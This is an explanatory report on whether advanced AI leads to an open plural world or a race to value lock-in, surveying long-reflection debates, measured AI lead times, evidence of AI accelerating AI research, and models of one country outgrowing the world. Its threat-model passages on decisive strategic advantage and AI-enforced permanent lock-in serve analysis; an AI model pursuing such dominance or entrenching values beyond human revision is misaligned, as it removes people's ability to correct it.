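# Without coordinated moral deliberation, would advanced AI leave an open plural world or a race to lock-in?

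## What do defenders and critics of a long reflection disagree about?

The long reflection is a proposed long period in which humanity would avoid irreversible choices while it deliberates about what is valuable. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord did the most to spread the idea, MacAskill in interviews from 2018 and Ord in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Both are prominent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good.

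Critics of a long reflection answer that people in a plural world already correct their moral mistakes. Countries, parties and religious traditions try different things, others watch the results, and the failures lose support. In this report, "open pluralism" means such a world, with many independent powers and value systems, where people can still notice, contest and reverse their mistakes.

Defenders of the reflection doubt that open pluralism will last. They argue that advanced AI may let whoever gets ahead first lock in their values permanently, and that without coordination the world could drift into a race whose winner ends pluralism for everyone else. The disagreement is partly philosophical and partly about forecasts of how large leads in AI will become, what a leader could do with one, and what will happen if nobody wins.

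### From centuries to a million years

Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then hold the long reflection, and finally achieve its potential. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or inescapable dystopia. Existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of this part of Ord's book, repeats his example. If humanity reduced the risk to 1 percent per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be above 90 percent.

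The same numbers apply to the reflection. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 37 percent (0.99^100), and the chance of surviving a million years is practically nil. The institutions that keep the risk low must therefore exist before a very long reflection starts and keep improving while it lasts.

Early estimates of how long the reflection would last differ by a factor of thousands. *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), by a researcher who posts as MichaelA, collects them. Ord's guess is "centuries (or more)", with longer still for a project such as settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach anyway. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre, gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years". MacAskill pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years in one interview, and in another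 said that it might be "a million years or something". His reason is that the Earth has perhaps half a billion to a billion habitable years left, so a million-year pause would use up only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of them. MichaelA suspected that humanity would, and should, spend less than 10,000 years on it.

The two philosophers also differ on what people would do during the reflection. MacAskill imagines a research project, carried out once extinction risk is almost zero and intelligence and knowledge far exceed today's. Until it is finished, nobody would settle the stars or build civilisation in one particular way. He wants this because even clever people who took ethics seriously have made moral errors, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery. MacAskill would let AI systems supply arguments but leave the judgements to people, at least at first, and he thinks it reckless to tell an obedient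 AI to find out what is right and then do it.

Ord's version is looser, since life and progress in most areas would continue. He compares it to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields. People could act before finishing the inquiry, but they would need to be confident enough in the broad outline of their aim before taking each bold step that might be irreversible.

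MacAskill still worries about premature commitment. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he argues against aiming at any specific utopia, because trying to lock in today's best guesses could permanently entrench errors that nobody can yet see. He also argues that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) than for any single actor to do so.

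### Popper and the case for small steps

Critics of a long reflection start from an argument older than the proposal, which Karl Popper made in his main political books, written during the Second World War. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he favored "piecemeal social engineering" over the "utopian" kind. The piecemeal reformer picks a concrete evil such as unemployment, changes one institution, looks at the effects and adjusts. Changing one thing at a time gives people some hope of telling what caused what. The utopian planner remodels the whole of society to a blueprint. Larger changes have larger unforeseen consequences, so the planner ends up improvising.

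Popper thought that the politics made matters worse. A blueprint for everything requires concentrated power, which discourages criticism, and without criticism the planners can't see their mistakes. So he valued elections because they let people get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, not because he thought majorities were wise.

None of this clearly counts against a long reflection. Popper's target was a planner who already knows what the ideal society looks like, and Ord and MacAskill want to put off deciding that. But the pause itself would need engineering on a grand scale, because somebody would have to stop irreversible steps everywhere for a very long time. Two later critics attack this requirement.

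In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson argued that a few rules could not prevent irreversible change, because such change is not rare. Millions of small choices, correlated across people and over time, add up within a few decades to changes that a society could undo only with enormous difficulty. Hanson thought that preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and that such coordination would deserve the name "world government". He added that such a regime might never end.

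Stocker (2020) argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that the order of the phases is a problem, because humanity may have to make momentous decisions before the reflection that was supposed to examine them. Removing the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a global government or a single hegemon with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Another such decision is whether to enhance human intelligence, which MacAskill mentions as a possible aid to the deliberation.

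Stocker then asks why anyone would keep to the pause. If a group believed that the first to explore the galaxy would gain more than it risked, it would have a selfish reason to break the pause, and once others expected that, they would have less reason to wait too. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could enforce the pause, and over 10,000 years some 500 generations would have to live under them. A much shorter reflection, with enormous computers doing the philosophy in days, would avoid part of this problem. But people would still have to build the computers first, and they could make the fatal choice while doing so.

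Stocker also doubts that there is a final answer for the reflection to find. Following Isaiah Berlin, he holds that genuine values can exclude one another, as the classical and Christian ideals of a good state have done for two thousand years. This objection has less force against MacAskill's position than it may seem, because he allows that the reflection might end in a compromise, with different parts of civilisation devoted to different values.

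Defenders reply that critics exaggerate the proposal when they call it world government. MichaelA points out that it would allow any action that people are already confident is not a major, irreversible mistake. Ord wants only the bare minimum of binding international constraints, and he warns that a homogeneous world state might itself lock in bad values. Yet his own examples of steps that call for prior reflection include genetically improving human biology and giving people the freedom to adopt radically new biological forms. Clinics, parents and individuals all over the world could make those choices separately, so enforcing a ban would require policing at that level. Hanson and Stocker have the stronger argument so far. MichaelA concedes that probably nobody has a detailed account of how to stop unilateral moves, and adds only that a humanity which had reached existential security would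 presumably have found some answers on the way.

Popper's side also has a weakness. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, defends the open society but thinks Popper offered a false choice between mending one institution and rebuilding everything. Some problems are so entangled that fixing one worsens another, and reformers then do better to consider them together. Alexander borrows from evolutionary biology the image of a landscape, where height represents how well a society works. Small steps uphill lead to the nearest peak, but a much higher one may lie across a valley that small improvements can't cross.

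This bears on MacAskill's point about Aristotle, because a society could remove every error within reach and still be comfortable with a very large one. But Alexander's remedy is far milder than a long reflection. He mostly agrees with Popper about the limits of central planning, and he cites Soviet factories whose managers met their targets by using more raw material, which made chandeliers heavy enough to threaten the ceilings.

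### When a mistake cannot be undone

Defenders have a stronger argument when they draw on Popper's own method of trial and error, which works only if people can try again after a mistake. A country can repeal a bad insurance scheme or vote out an incompetent leader. Ord observes that this approach fails for existential catastrophes because nobody is left to learn from them. With advanced AI, the same reasoning extends from extinction to power and values, because if a ruler or an ideology could make itself impossible to remove, a political mistake would be as permanent as extinction.

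Popper's theory allows for this. He denied that history has laws and held that every trend depends on conditions that may change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a trend towards freedom that a new technology disrupts by making authoritarian rule easier. Whether AI is such a technology is a factual question that Popper's work does not settle.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the worry. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost all human work at least as well as people can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years, because machines could store the values exactly and carry them out without human successors who might think differently. They state that this is a claim about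 what could happen, and they discuss only briefly how likely it is.

Their definition of lock-in is in terms of probability. Lock-in of some feature of the long-run future occurs at a given time if two things hold:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, only a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability.

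The probabilities are those that an imaginary, very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like this one, so lock-in could happen without anyone at the time noticing. Human extinction is one case of lock-in. Global value lock-in is a narrower category. It happens when the values that powerful actors might come to adopt shrink from a wide range to a much smaller subset, so that all of them hold values from that subset and it is very unlikely that any will adopt others. The lock-in need not last for ever. Finnveden and colleagues count a period of millions of years if it substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

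Ord had defined lock-in differently, as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This definition leaves unclear for whom change must be almost impossible. If a government hands its security to AI systems built to oppose certain reforms, the reforms might be impossible, or it might just be that nobody in power wants them. Defining lock-in by the probability of change avoids this problem. But as proponents of that definition acknowledge, it puts a rash decree by one person in the same category as the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to objections but has deliberated for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. A successful long reflection would therefore probably end in lock-in too. Defenders of a long reflection object to lock-in that comes too early, before anyone has checked the values that are about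 to become permanent.

### Four links from a lead to lasting values

The claim that a race could end open pluralism has several parts, and people who reject it may be rejecting quite different ones. It breaks into four links:

1. A first mover (a company, state or coalition) builds AI far more capable than its rivals' and gains a large lead.
2. The lead can become dominance, through economic growth or through force.
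3. The holder uses that dominance to impose its rule or its values.
4. The values it imposes last.

Dominance here means what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The size of a lead in AI is therefore not enough to establish dominance, since much depends on what rivals already have, including nuclear weapons.

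Whoever gains such an advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States did not attempt world domination during its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s, though it is debatable whether the monopoly would have been enough to succeed.

Even proponents are uneasy about whether the values would last. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, says in *Weak point in “most important century”* that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his case. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy, not super thorough".

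People who disagree only moderately about each link can end up with very different estimates of the probability of lock-in by a first mover. To use hypothetical numbers, someone who gives each of the four links a probability of 0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, for the whole chain, while someone who gives each link 0.5 gets about 0.06.

The total also doesn't show which links a person doubts. A third person might give three of the links 0.9 and the remaining one 0.1. Her total is about 0.07, almost the same as that of the person who is undecided about everything, but new evidence would change their totals by very different amounts. If she raised her doubtful link to 0.5, her total would rise to 0.36, whereas if the undecided person raised one link from 0.5 to 0.9, that total would only reach 0.11.

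Each probability is conditional on the earlier links in the chain. For example, the probability that someone would use dominance applies to a world where someone already has a decisive strategic advantage, which is very different from the present one. The links may also share causes. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by doing AI research, could create a large lead and might also make that lead easier to turn into dominance. A reader who thinks dominance is unlikely in general should perhaps think it much more likely given that kind of lead. Multiplying unconditional probabilities would count some of the reader's doubts twice.

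A small product may understate the overall risk, because the chain describes one attempt by one first mover and there may be others. Finnveden and colleagues note that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should expect to end up in one over a long enough period. If each attempt had a 0.06 chance of success, ten independent attempts would give about a 46 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts would not be independent, because people who had just defeated one might guard better against the next, or might be too exhausted to.

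### Plural and self-correcting are separate properties

The critics' picture of open pluralism combines having several powers that can check one another with people's ability to find and reverse mistakes. Writers on the subject call a world with several such powers multipolar, and a world with one dominant power unipolar. Sparta, Popper's favourite cautionary example, shows that having many powers doesn't guarantee that people can correct mistakes. It was one of many independent Greek cities, yet it kept its own institutions rigid for generations through censorship, military schooling and strict limits on contact with foreigners.

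Once the two properties come apart, at least five outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Powers | Can people still reverse mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Open pluralism | Many | Yes, by argument, example and the removal of rulers |
| A plural world frozen in place | Many | No, because each power's values or position have become fixed |
| A plural world driven by competition | Many | Seldom, because whoever corrects a mistake may lose ground to rivals |
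| One entrenched power | One | No |
| One power or coalition open to revision | One | Yes, through whatever channels it keeps open |

A plural world could become fixed in more than one way. Finnveden and colleagues describe independent groups sending waves of colonists in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. They also suggest that values might settle without anyone trying to fix them if people stopped dying of old age, no important technology remained to invent, and AI systems served any goal equally well with few resources.

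MacAskill once tentatively suggested a deliberate variant, in which each of ten billion people would receive an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and could then trade. He thought the result might be pretty good, but worried that, if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners would miss it.

Competition is a different danger because the world keeps changing without anyone steering it. Agriculture is a mild historical example. It let larger groups live close together, which favoured hierarchy, and values that accepted hierarchy probably spread as a result, whether or not anyone had weighed them against the older egalitarian ones. In the extreme case, intelligent life would evolve towards whatever reproduces best. Such a world would have many powers, and some might understand what was going wrong, but any that stopped competing would lose out to the rest.

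A single power, however, could still be open to change. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Ord similarly compares his safeguards to a constitution, which later generations can amend, but only with difficulty. A long reflection strong enough to stop every defector could be a power of this kind, as could a dominant coalition of democracies that kept its elections and tolerated its critics. Popper would have first asked whether the channels for revision would stay open once one body had the power to close them.

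The four links lead to only one outcome in the table, entrenched power. A critic who refutes one of them, for instance by showing that leads in AI are always short, makes that outcome less likely but doesn't show that open pluralism will survive. The frozen world and the competitive one don't require a winner, and both become somewhat more likely if the race produces none, because some of the probability of entrenched power shifts to them.

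## How large are leads in AI, and how long do they last?

The first of the four links requires someone to gain a large lead. The size of today's leads depends on whether we compare companies or countries. Leading companies overtake one another every few months. American companies as a group have stayed ahead of Chinese ones on most measures since at least 2023, though usually by less than a year.

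Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index. Most AI tests stop being useful within one to three years because the best models start to answer nearly everything correctly. The index combines many tests into one score, so a model from 2023 can be compared on the same scale with one from 2026.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the top place had changed hands 17 times. The median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at a little over three months.

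Companies lead for longer than individual models do, because they often beat their own records. Globaia, a site that charts the same index, shows that the record had passed from one lab to another only 12 times by late 2026. Excluding GPT-4's first year, a lab's lead lasted a little under three months on average.

Some changes in the lead were also too small to mean much. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which displaced it a few weeks later, scores 157.7. The uncertainty range for each runs from about 155 to 165, so GPT-5.4 Pro may not have been better.

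### How far behind are the pursuers?

Most of the labs trying to catch up are Chinese, and many of them publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The leading American labs keep their best models closed. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that the newest open model matches and counting the months between their releases.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the leading models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and found an average lag of four months. But their test is lenient, because it counts an open model as level with an older leader unless the leader is significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. When they required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same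 as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The true lag is therefore probably closer to six months than four.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese lab Zhipu AI released in June, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and an almost seven-month-old one on the network attack. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had shrunk.

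But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

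Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, according to Epoch AI. CAISI put one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap.

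Other measurements suggest that there is hardly any gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap between a Chinese model and the leader on the LiveBench test had shrunk to less than 3 percent (81.1 against 83.4), from 15 percent earlier in the year.

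These percentages are weaker evidence than the lags in months. A 3 percent difference doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time, and it may represent half a year's work where strong models score close together near the top of a test. Labs can also tune their models to public tests. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private testing than in DeepSeek's own report.

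Measuring a lead in months is also imprecise, because the frontier advances in steps. A pursuer's score usually falls between those of two older leading models, and scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching it to the weaker one overstates the lag, while matching it to the stronger one understates it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) uses the stronger model, so the estimated lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 is probably too short.

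The gap seems to have grown again in the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and suggests that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. In June the best open model scored 51 and the leader 60, but Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

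### What shortens a lead, and what lengthens it

Ideas spread through published papers and people who change jobs. Even the news that a method works helps followers skip the experiments that failed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, changed the trend at the frontier in late 2024. By February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had briefly matched the best American system, so the most important advance of that period gave its inventors a lead of months.

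Followers can also learn from a rival's product through distillation. A lab sends the rival's model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning steps, and trains its own model to reproduce them. Many observers think Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of those labs deny it.

Distillation alone can't put a follower in the lead, since it needs a better model to copy. It also teaches only what the questions put to that model cover, which The Decoder suggests as a possible reason why Kimi K3 was weak at exploiting software flaws. Theft would be faster, because a thief who copied a model's parameters would have the whole model at once. But the thief would still need enough chips to run it, and the owner would already be training its successor.

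Chips are the main thing followers can't copy. Training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of them, and American companies have far more money to buy them. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, though Business Today adds that the Chinese figure probably leaves out much state funding.

American export controls widen this difference. Chinese labs avoided some restrictions by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules. Zhipu AI has since reportedly postponed releases. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, but according to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs at most 2 quadrillion operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Huawei would need very large numbers of chips to compensate.

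Leaders can also close the other channels. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and American labs increasingly hide their models' reasoning from users.

They also keep quiet about their methods. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study its internal data for 11 weeks, then removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

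### Models that nobody outside can use

All the lags above are between models that the public can use or that outsiders have tested, but companies may have better ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report describes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's current pace of progress at 1.7 times its historical pace, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 when METR included the unreleased models.

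Rivals also can't distill a model that a company keeps internal, so the leader uses its best system for research while rivals learn from an older one. Pursuers have unreleased models too, so the gap between released models understates the true gap only if leaders hold back more than pursuers do. Leaders probably do, because a lab trying to win customers from a stronger competitor has more reason to release its best work quickly. But there are no good public data on what Chinese labs haven't released.

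### Why the same lag can matter more later

How much power a lead of a few months gives depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every D months, a lag of L months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). Globaia gives a current doubling time of about four months for the length of task that AI can do on its own. At that rate, a four-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2. The factor would be 4 if the doubling time fell to two months, and 16 if it fell to one. For a seven-month lag, the three factors are about 3.4, 11 and 128.

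These are ratios of task length, and a system that can work on a task 16 times as long isn't necessarily 16 times as useful in a war or a market. Still, the arithmetic means that the leader could pull away in capability even if its lead in time stayed short.

Pursuers could prevent this by catching up faster. If the doubling time halves, the lag must also halve to keep the ratio the same. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag in hacking fell from eight months in 2025 to five and a half in 2026. That drop would offset a frontier moving about 1.45 times as fast, but not one moving twice as fast.

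### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most likely cause of much shorter doubling times is AI that does AI research. Until recently, there was little evidence that AI was speeding up progress in this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, a new method that could speed up progress whether or not AI helped to invent it.

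Estimates from inside the labs were hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, partly because its staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much. Two months later, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) noted that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this he calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good, line for line, as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

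In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, estimating that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures the share of work that Claude leads, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A larger speed-up would require AI to help people do the work they still lead faster.

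METR's November report finds that this is roughly what has happened. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, mostly to its use as an assistant to human researchers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

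This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it has large gaps. METR would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on research in general. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR gave almost no weight to the staff's belief that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers must take much of the case on trust.

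A doubling of speed could also be a one-time gain. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI raises the speed of research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose one doubling of capability takes four months, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast and the next doubling 1.2 times as hard. The second doubling then takes 3.2 months, the third takes 2.6, and in theory infinitely many fit into 20 months. If each doubling instead makes research 1.2 times as fast and the next doubling 1.5 times as hard, the doublings take 4, 5 and then 6.25 months, so progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

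Nobody knows which case applies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, discusses a new paper that models whether such feedback could be strong enough. METR's investigators later saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But their understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more, and they said they weren't confident in it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi reads the finding as a sign that fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

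### A sudden break or continued close pursuit?

People who expect close pursuit to continue can point to the record since early 2024. No lab has stayed in first place for long, and followers soon matched even the step to reasoning models. There are also more followers now. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American leaders but dozens of strong Chinese labs, so one lab's failure need not end the pursuit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese developers all report that AI has sped up their research. If everyone speeds up equally, followers will stay about as many months behind as they are now.

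Those who expect this trend to break reply that the record is weak evidence about the future, because it comes from a period when trailing labs could rent chips, read papers and query the leaders' best models. All three are becoming harder. The leader's advantage may also start to compound, because a lab with better internal models and more chips to run them on has, in effect, more and better researchers.

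This argument applies better to countries than to companies. Export controls and defences against distillation hold back Chinese labs, but Google and OpenAI have plenty of chips, hire from the same pool of researchers as Anthropic and have unreleased models too. The United States therefore seems more likely to pull far ahead of China than a single company is to pull far ahead of everyone else.

A single company could still break away if its research sped up and its rivals' did not. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves twice as fast as it did in the past. Suppose two labs start level and one begins improving twice as fast as the other. After a year, the slower lab would be where the faster one had been six months earlier, and after two years it would be a year behind. But METR studied only Anthropic, and no outsider has made a comparable measurement inside OpenAI, Google or any Chinese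 lab.

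## Could a country with a lead in AI outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead in AI threatens open pluralism only if the leader can turn it into dominance. It might do this by force, or by growing until its economy dwarfed every other. The fullest account of the second route is Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation, where MacAskill also works. Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't consider whether rivals would intervene by force, and he says he holds his conclusions lightly.

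### Why the larger economy would pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes never change, so one that is eight times as large as the other will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects AGI to change this, because people could then turn output into more workers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so a country that kept adding machines eventually ran short of labour. If AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all skilled workers, more output would buy more labour, which would produce more output.

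Something similar may have happened before. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world economic growth sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, extra output supported a larger population, but then richer societies began having fewer children.

The simplest way to model this is to let the growth rate rise with the size of the economy. Under exponential growth, output Y grows at a fixed rate g, so dY/dt = gY. If the growth rate is kY instead, then dY/dt = kY². Dividing by Y² and integrating from the starting output Y0 gives 1/Y0 − 1/Y = kt, which rearranges to

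Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kY0), when output would be infinite. Any real economy would hit physical limits well before then, but it might follow the curve for a while.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, k is 0.001, and time is measured in years. The countries do not trade with or learn from each other. The larger economy initially grows at 6 percent a year and the smaller at 4 percent.

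| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower's output almost triples, but its share falls from 40 percent to 2 percent, mostly in the last few years.

If the two economies are linked, the leader does not outgrow the other country. Suppose trade and shared ideas make each country's growth rate depend on combined output. If A and B are the two outputs, then dA/dt = k(A + B)A and dB/dt = k(A + B)B. Both grow at the same percentage rate, k(A + B), so their shares stay at 60 and 40 percent. Both also grow faster than they would alone. After nine years the leader has an output of 600, compared with 130 on its own.

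### Trade and the need for a majority

That is why trade is the first objection Davidson considers. A country that stopped trading would be competing with the combined economy of the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so if it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or trading bloc needs to start with more than half of world output.

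On whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson points to Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American economy is now a third the size of the rest of the world's. If AI made that ratio eight times as large, the United States would produce about 70 percent of world output. China now produces about 20 percent, a quarter as much as the rest of the world, and the same increase would raise its share to two thirds.

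The comparison shows that a new technology can greatly change countries' shares of world output, but it is weak evidence that one country could quickly gain a majority. On Davidson's figures, Britain's share rose from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. It never came near half, and other countries industrialised and overtook Britain.

A bloc of countries could start with a majority of world output. By Davidson's count, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over 50 percent. But losing any one member would leave them with less than half, and a bare majority increases its share very slowly. In the simple model, a leader that starts with 60 percent reaches 90 percent after its output has grown 16-fold. A leader that starts with 50.5 percent must grow about 400-fold to reach 90 percent, and might run into physical limits before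 then.

However, dominance may not require 90 percent. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode from January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of a rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology, which is about how long economies have recently taken to double.

The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Chip production, for example, depends on the Dutch company ASML, whose machines the United States could not replace quickly. Davidson replies that a sudden break in trade would hurt everyone. If output fell to a third on both sides, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so. The leading country could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of a break to get a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead. If its output was doubling every year or faster, a few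 weeks of slower growth might seem acceptable.

This reply is convincing only if the leader can rebuild the missing industries quickly. If rebuilding takes years, the leader loses a lot, judging by the gap between 130 and 600 in the linked example. A supplier like ASML could also demand a big share of the gains, or wait a few months and deal with whoever comes second in AI. *How to make the future better* recommends that democracies other than the United States expand their role in the chip supply chain, partly to stop any single country from becoming a hegemon.

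### Why copying is the hardest problem for a leader

Davidson is most uncertain about technological diffusion, his third objection. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades.

Copying matters so much because how much larger the leader becomes depends on how many years the follower is behind. A country whose economy is 50 percent larger than a rival's is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3 percent a year. If both move along the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lag amounts to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. But if copying has cut the lag to two years by then, the leader is only twice as large.

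The leader would also have to restrain its own companies. American firms would compete to sell AI services, chips and robots abroad. Each sale would make the country richer, but foreigners would also learn something from it. The government would have to block sales that profited both sides. Davidson doubts that a country as loosely coordinated as the United States would do this, especially to other democracies.

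He thinks there would be a very strong incentive to trade after AGI. The leader would have a huge supply of cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers would be in other countries. An American AI might direct German workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany too. Even if American companies kept much of the profit, the machines would be abroad, where other governments could tax them. Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race that follows.

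A good reply to Davidson is that diffusion has kept leads small in a world where people do both the inventing and the copying. If AI made a leader's progress 100 times as fast, then in the six months human engineers took to dissect a new product, the leader would make as much progress as it used to make in 50 years. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems rather than thousands of employees would hold the secrets.

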